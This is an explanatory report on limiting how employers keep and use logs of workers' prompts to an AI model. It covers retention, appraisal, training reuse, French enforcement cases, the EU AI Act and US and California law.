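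Deleting logs creates a problem for anyone who later needs them as evidence. A customer may dispute a March bill in September, and a company may not notice a leak for months. Deletion also leaves copies behind if somebody has already exported the log or pasted a few lines into a personnel file, and a legal hold can prevent deletion.

Deleting data protects workers better than compensation after a leak. In December 2025 Denmark's Supreme Court ruled on the theft of a municipality's laptop that held data on about 20,000 people. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin of European court decisions, the people who sued got nothing because there was no proof that anyone had opened the data or that the theft had harmed them. The court accepted that fear can count as damage, but only if it is real and has an objective basis. An agent whose prompts were stolen could have the same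 trouble getting compensation.

### Barring use in appraisal and discipline

This limit addresses the best-documented harm, which is to people who expect someone to judge them. It could also make the assistant more useful if agents then asked it about things they didn't know.

Employers may lose less from these limits than they expect. Trade association representatives told GAO that most digital surveillance tools were designed for safety and security, so they could be poor at measuring productivity. A log of a worker's prompts to an AI assistant has the same weakness, since it doesn't show how well the worker dealt with customers.

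Under the GDPR, whether a new purpose for personal data is compatible with the original one depends partly on how closely the two are connected, what people would reasonably expect and how the new use could affect them. Each of these factors would make it hard for an employer to justify appraising workers on prompts it collected to trace leaks.

A complete ban would be hard to defend, however. If an agent used the assistant to plan the theft of customers' data, the company should be able to dismiss her for it. A sensible exception would cover serious misconduct of kinds the company had listed in advance. The company could use evidence of the misconduct it was investigating, but not other embarrassing things it found during the search. Otherwise one complaint could lead to a search through months of messages, as it did at BT.

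A ban on using an AI assistant's log in appraisals works only if the people who write the appraisals can't open the log. Suppose a supervisor sees in the log that an agent often asks the assistant about tariffs. He can't cite her questions, but he can listen to twenty of her calls instead of the usual five until he finds a mistake, and then cite that.

### Barring reuse for AI training

An employer that trains a system on its workers' prompts may capture skills they built up over years, a modern form of what Braverman feared. The system could also repeat private details from the prompts to other people.

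A ban would prevent the company from using good agents' prompts, which could help beginners and customers. The company could keep some of that benefit by asking agents to choose examples, paying them for each one and removing customers' details. It would get fewer examples, and they would probably be more flattering to the agents.

Contracts often leave gaps. A supplier's promise not to train on the data doesn't bind the employer, and terms like "improving the service" can cover almost any use. Once a model has been trained on a worker's prompts, removing their influence is much harder than deleting a file. A manager could also use the best worker's prompts to write a script, which takes her knowledge without training any AI.

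### Letting workers see their own record

An agent who can see what the company holds on her can correct a remark the software misattributed to her, or find the conversation that clears her. The record should also show who has searched it and why. The GDPR already entitles people to a copy of their personal data, usually within a month of asking.

The employer needs staff to answer requests for access and remove private information about other people, such as a colleague's drinking problem. It may also have to delay telling a worker about a search while it investigates her for theft. This work is manageable, but employers don't always comply. In 2024 the CNIL issued 16 decisions under its simplified procedure against organisations of all kinds for mishandling requests for access.

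An agent who can see her record still doesn't control it, because she learns of a search only after it has happened. She may also hesitate to ask for a copy if asking would make her look like a troublemaker.

### What France has enforced

Two French cases show how regulators and judges apply some of these limits. The larger one concerned the handheld scanners that Amazon's warehouse workers in France use to record each item they store or pack. The CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes three signals that Amazon calculated from the scans:

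- an error when somebody stored an item less than 1.25 seconds after scanning the previous one
- "idle time" when a scanner was inactive for ten minutes or more
- "latency" when it was inactive for between one and ten minutes.

In December 2023 the CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million. It ruled that all three signals were illegal because they tracked people so closely that workers might have to justify any pause. It also objected that Amazon kept all the data and the resulting statistics on every worker for 31 days. The CNIL thought supervisors could manage with live data and selected weekly figures for each person.

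Amazon appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court. In December 2025, the court held that the signals were lawful and cut the fine to €15 million, according to ACA-Europe. It found that the 1.25-second signal helped catch storage errors and didn't force anyone to work at a particular speed, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*. Idle time counted only after ten minutes, and the latency signal covered only the periods just before and after scheduled breaks, which is narrower than the CNIL's description suggests.

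The court agreed with the CNIL about retention. Amazon used the figures to plan work and to reassign, advise, train and assess workers, but hadn't shown why it needed to keep all of them for 31 days. The ruling suggests that an employer can't justify one long retention period for a whole log just by listing several purposes. If the electricity company needs prompts for six months to trace leaks, that doesn't justify letting trainers use them for that long. The ruling doesn't make 31 days a general maximum.

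The ruling also suggests that minimisation will not rule out detailed monitoring, since the court accepted a signal that measures fractions of a second. Enforcement was slow. Inspectors visited the warehouses in November 2019, six years before the final decision.

In the second, much smaller case, the CNIL fined a French real estate company €40,000 on 19 December 2024. The company's software counted a worker as inactive if she didn't touch her keyboard or mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes, and the company could cut her pay if she didn't justify or make up the time. The software also took screenshots every 3 to 15 minutes, as Lewis Silkin describes, and compared the time people spent on different websites and programs.

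The CNIL decided that the tracking was too intrusive to be justified by the company's legitimate interests and therefore had no legal basis. Screenshots could capture private information, and the inactivity figures didn't reliably measure working hours, since someone reading a printed contract, for example, would seem to have stopped working. The CNIL also found that telling staff about the software orally was not enough.

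Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* (2025) adds that several people viewed the tracking data through one shared administrator account, so nobody could trace who had looked at what. The company also had not done a data protection impact assessment, a written study of risks, which the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. An employer that logs every prompt under a worker's name would be wise to do one.

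The real estate company used cameras to prevent theft. They recorded sound and pictures continuously, including during breaks, and supervisors could watch on their phones. The CNIL found this excessive too. It has also punished organisations for recording all their telephone calls in full, which is relevant to call centres.

Most French penalties are small. In 2024 the CNIL issued 68 financial penalties under its simplified procedure, totalling €715,500 and averaging about €10,500. A large employer could treat that as a minor expense, though it might still want to avoid the publicity of a bigger case.

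### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, but those for workplace systems don't apply until 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. This amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

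From December 2027, an employer that uses a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, have competent people oversee the system and watch for problems. Before it starts using the system at work, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives, but the Act does not require it to get the workers' consent. It must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

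Workplace systems count as high-risk if their purpose is to make decisions such as promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. An assistant that answers questions about tariffs does none of these, so it is normally not high-risk. Logging the questions doesn't change that, although the GDPR still applies to the log.

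The position changes if the company buys software that scores each agent's prompts. The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Under the draft, routine tools with little effect on people can fall outside the rules, but not tools whose output materially affects workers' rights or prospects (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The Act exempts some lower-risk systems, but not those that profile people. Profiling includes automated processing of personal data to evaluate how well somebody works, so scoring an agent's prompts would almost certainly count.

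Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that, under the draft, suppliers of general-purpose assistants who want to avoid the heavier duties should exclude high-risk uses consistently in their technical documents, marketing and contracts. A supplier couldn't exclude appraisal in its contract and then advertise the assistant as a way to find weak staff. If a supervisor pasted a month of prompts into an ordinary assistant and asked it to rank his staff, that would probably be a high-risk use. The employer could then take on the supplier's duties, because it had changed the system's purpose.

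The high-risk duties don't apply to a supervisor who reads the same prompts and ranks the agents by hand, even if his ranking is unfair, because he isn't using AI to judge them. Anyone who wants to keep prompt logs out of appraisals in Europe therefore has to rely mainly on data protection law and collective agreements.

### The United States

No federal law in the United States sets a general limit on how much employers may record about their workers or how long they may keep it. Several agencies had published advice on how older laws apply to digital monitoring, but they removed most of it in 2025. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), agencies formally withdrew some of this advice and took other advice off their websites without formally withdrawing it.

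| Agency | What it had published | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), General Counsel | A 2022 memo arguing that intrusive monitoring can interfere with workers' right to organise | Withdrawn in February |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | 2024 guidance that credit-reporting law can cover scores of workers that employers buy from other companies | Withdrawn in May |
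| Department of Labor | 2024 best practices, including human oversight, openness and a way for workers to correct data | Off the website by January, under review in June |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | 2022 advice on algorithms and disabled workers | Taken off the website, under review |

The CFPB's guidance came closest to setting limits on data. Under its reading of the law, an employer that bought a surveillance-based score of a worker would generally need her consent. If the employer used the score against her, it would have to tell her so and explain how to dispute mistakes. The guidance could have covered an outside company that rated workers' prompts, but probably not an employer that read its own log.

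Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the law behind it. Workers can still bring complaints about discrimination, safety or interference with organising, and courts can still agree with the old advice. But in the NLRB memo, the General Counsel mainly promised to argue for new protections, so withdrawing it took away that support more than any existing rule.

California has stronger rules. Since January 2023, the California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees of the businesses it regulates, which are mostly larger companies and those that trade heavily in personal data. Employers must tell workers what data they collect, why they collect it and how long they keep it. Workers can ask to see, correct or delete their data, although employers can refuse deletion for several reasons. Employers may also collect, use and keep data only as far as is reasonably necessary and proportionate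 to the purpose, which is close to the European principle of data minimisation.

New regulations under the Act took effect in January 2026. They require a risk assessment when an employer uses automated processing to infer things like performance at work from systematic observation of its staff. From January 2027, employers must also give workers notice and other rights when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions such as pay, promotion and dismissal. As with the EU's AI Act, the rules on automated decisions wouldn't apply if a supervisor read the log and decided for himself. Workers can generally sue under the Act only over data breaches, so they depend on public officials to enforce the rest.

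In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have required employers to tell workers about automated decision systems and barred them from relying solely on such systems to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice rules would cover even harmless tools. Two other bills also did not become law that year. AB 1221 would have required notice of workplace surveillance and restricted some of the data collected, and AB 1331 would have limited monitoring in places such as changing rooms and break areas. California therefore ended 2025 without a general law on workplace surveillance.

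California's courts provide some protection for privacy at work. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), the state's Supreme Court did not hold an employer liable for hiding a camera in an office. But according to Adem and colleagues, the court accepted that monitoring for a legitimate purpose can still violate privacy if it is highly intrusive or disproportionate. A worker would have to bring an expensive lawsuit to find out whether a year of logged AI prompts meets that standard.

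### One log for courts, regulators and security

Employers often object to limits on logs because the limits conflict with other rules that require companies to keep records. American brokerage firms, for example, must keep many business communications for at least three years, and a company that expects a lawsuit may not destroy relevant evidence. But a duty to keep records doesn't give everyone permission to read them, and a company can satisfy a court or regulator while preventing supervisors from opening the log.

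The electricity company could keep one log and divide it by purpose. The periods below are examples, because the right ones depend on the industry and country.

| Need | What the company keeps | Who can open it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping leaks | Alerts from the automatic check | Security staff | Six months |
| Tracing leaks found later | Times, files used and a code for each worker | Security staff, who get a name only for a specific incident | Six months |
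| Customers' disputes | The text of conversations, encrypted | An investigator outside the call centre, with a second person's approval | 90 days, or until a dispute ends |
| A regulator's rule | Only the text that the rule covers, encrypted | Compliance staff | The legal minimum |
| Managing licences | Whether each person used the assistant that month | The person who buys licences | Until the next renewal |

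Suppose a customer complains that an agent quoted the wrong night tariff. The investigator searches the logs from the day of the call for the customer's account number, copies the matching conversation into the complaint file and leaves the rest unread. The investigator tells the supervisor whether the mistake came from the AI assistant. The agent gets the whole conversation so that she can defend herself.

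The investigator doesn't pass on a worker's question about her wrist if the search turns one up, but does pass on a plan to sell customers' data, because the company told staff beforehand that it would act on such plans.

A lawsuit makes it harder to separate the records a company should keep from those it should delete. At the start, lawyers may not know which prompts matter, so they may reasonably tell the company to stop deleting anything from the agent's account. That instruction should not give anyone new access to the records. Once both sides know what the dispute is about, the company can ask to resume deleting the records that aren't relevant.

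The 90-day limit is also a compromise, because if a customer disputes a March bill in September, the company will already have deleted the conversation. The company could reduce this problem by saving the assistant's final answer in the customer's file whenever an agent relies on it to quote a price. It should leave out the agent's questions, because supervisors can usually open customers' files.

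This arrangement costs money, and small firms may struggle to find an independent investigator, though they could hire one on the rare occasions they need a search. It also depends on the employer obeying its own rules. A works council or outside auditor could compare each search with the reason given for it, and check whether the employer has used anything from the log in an appraisal.

A new manager could still abolish these limits with one email. To prevent this, the company could write them into employment contracts or a collective agreement, and promise that any looser policy will apply only to prompts workers write after hearing about it.
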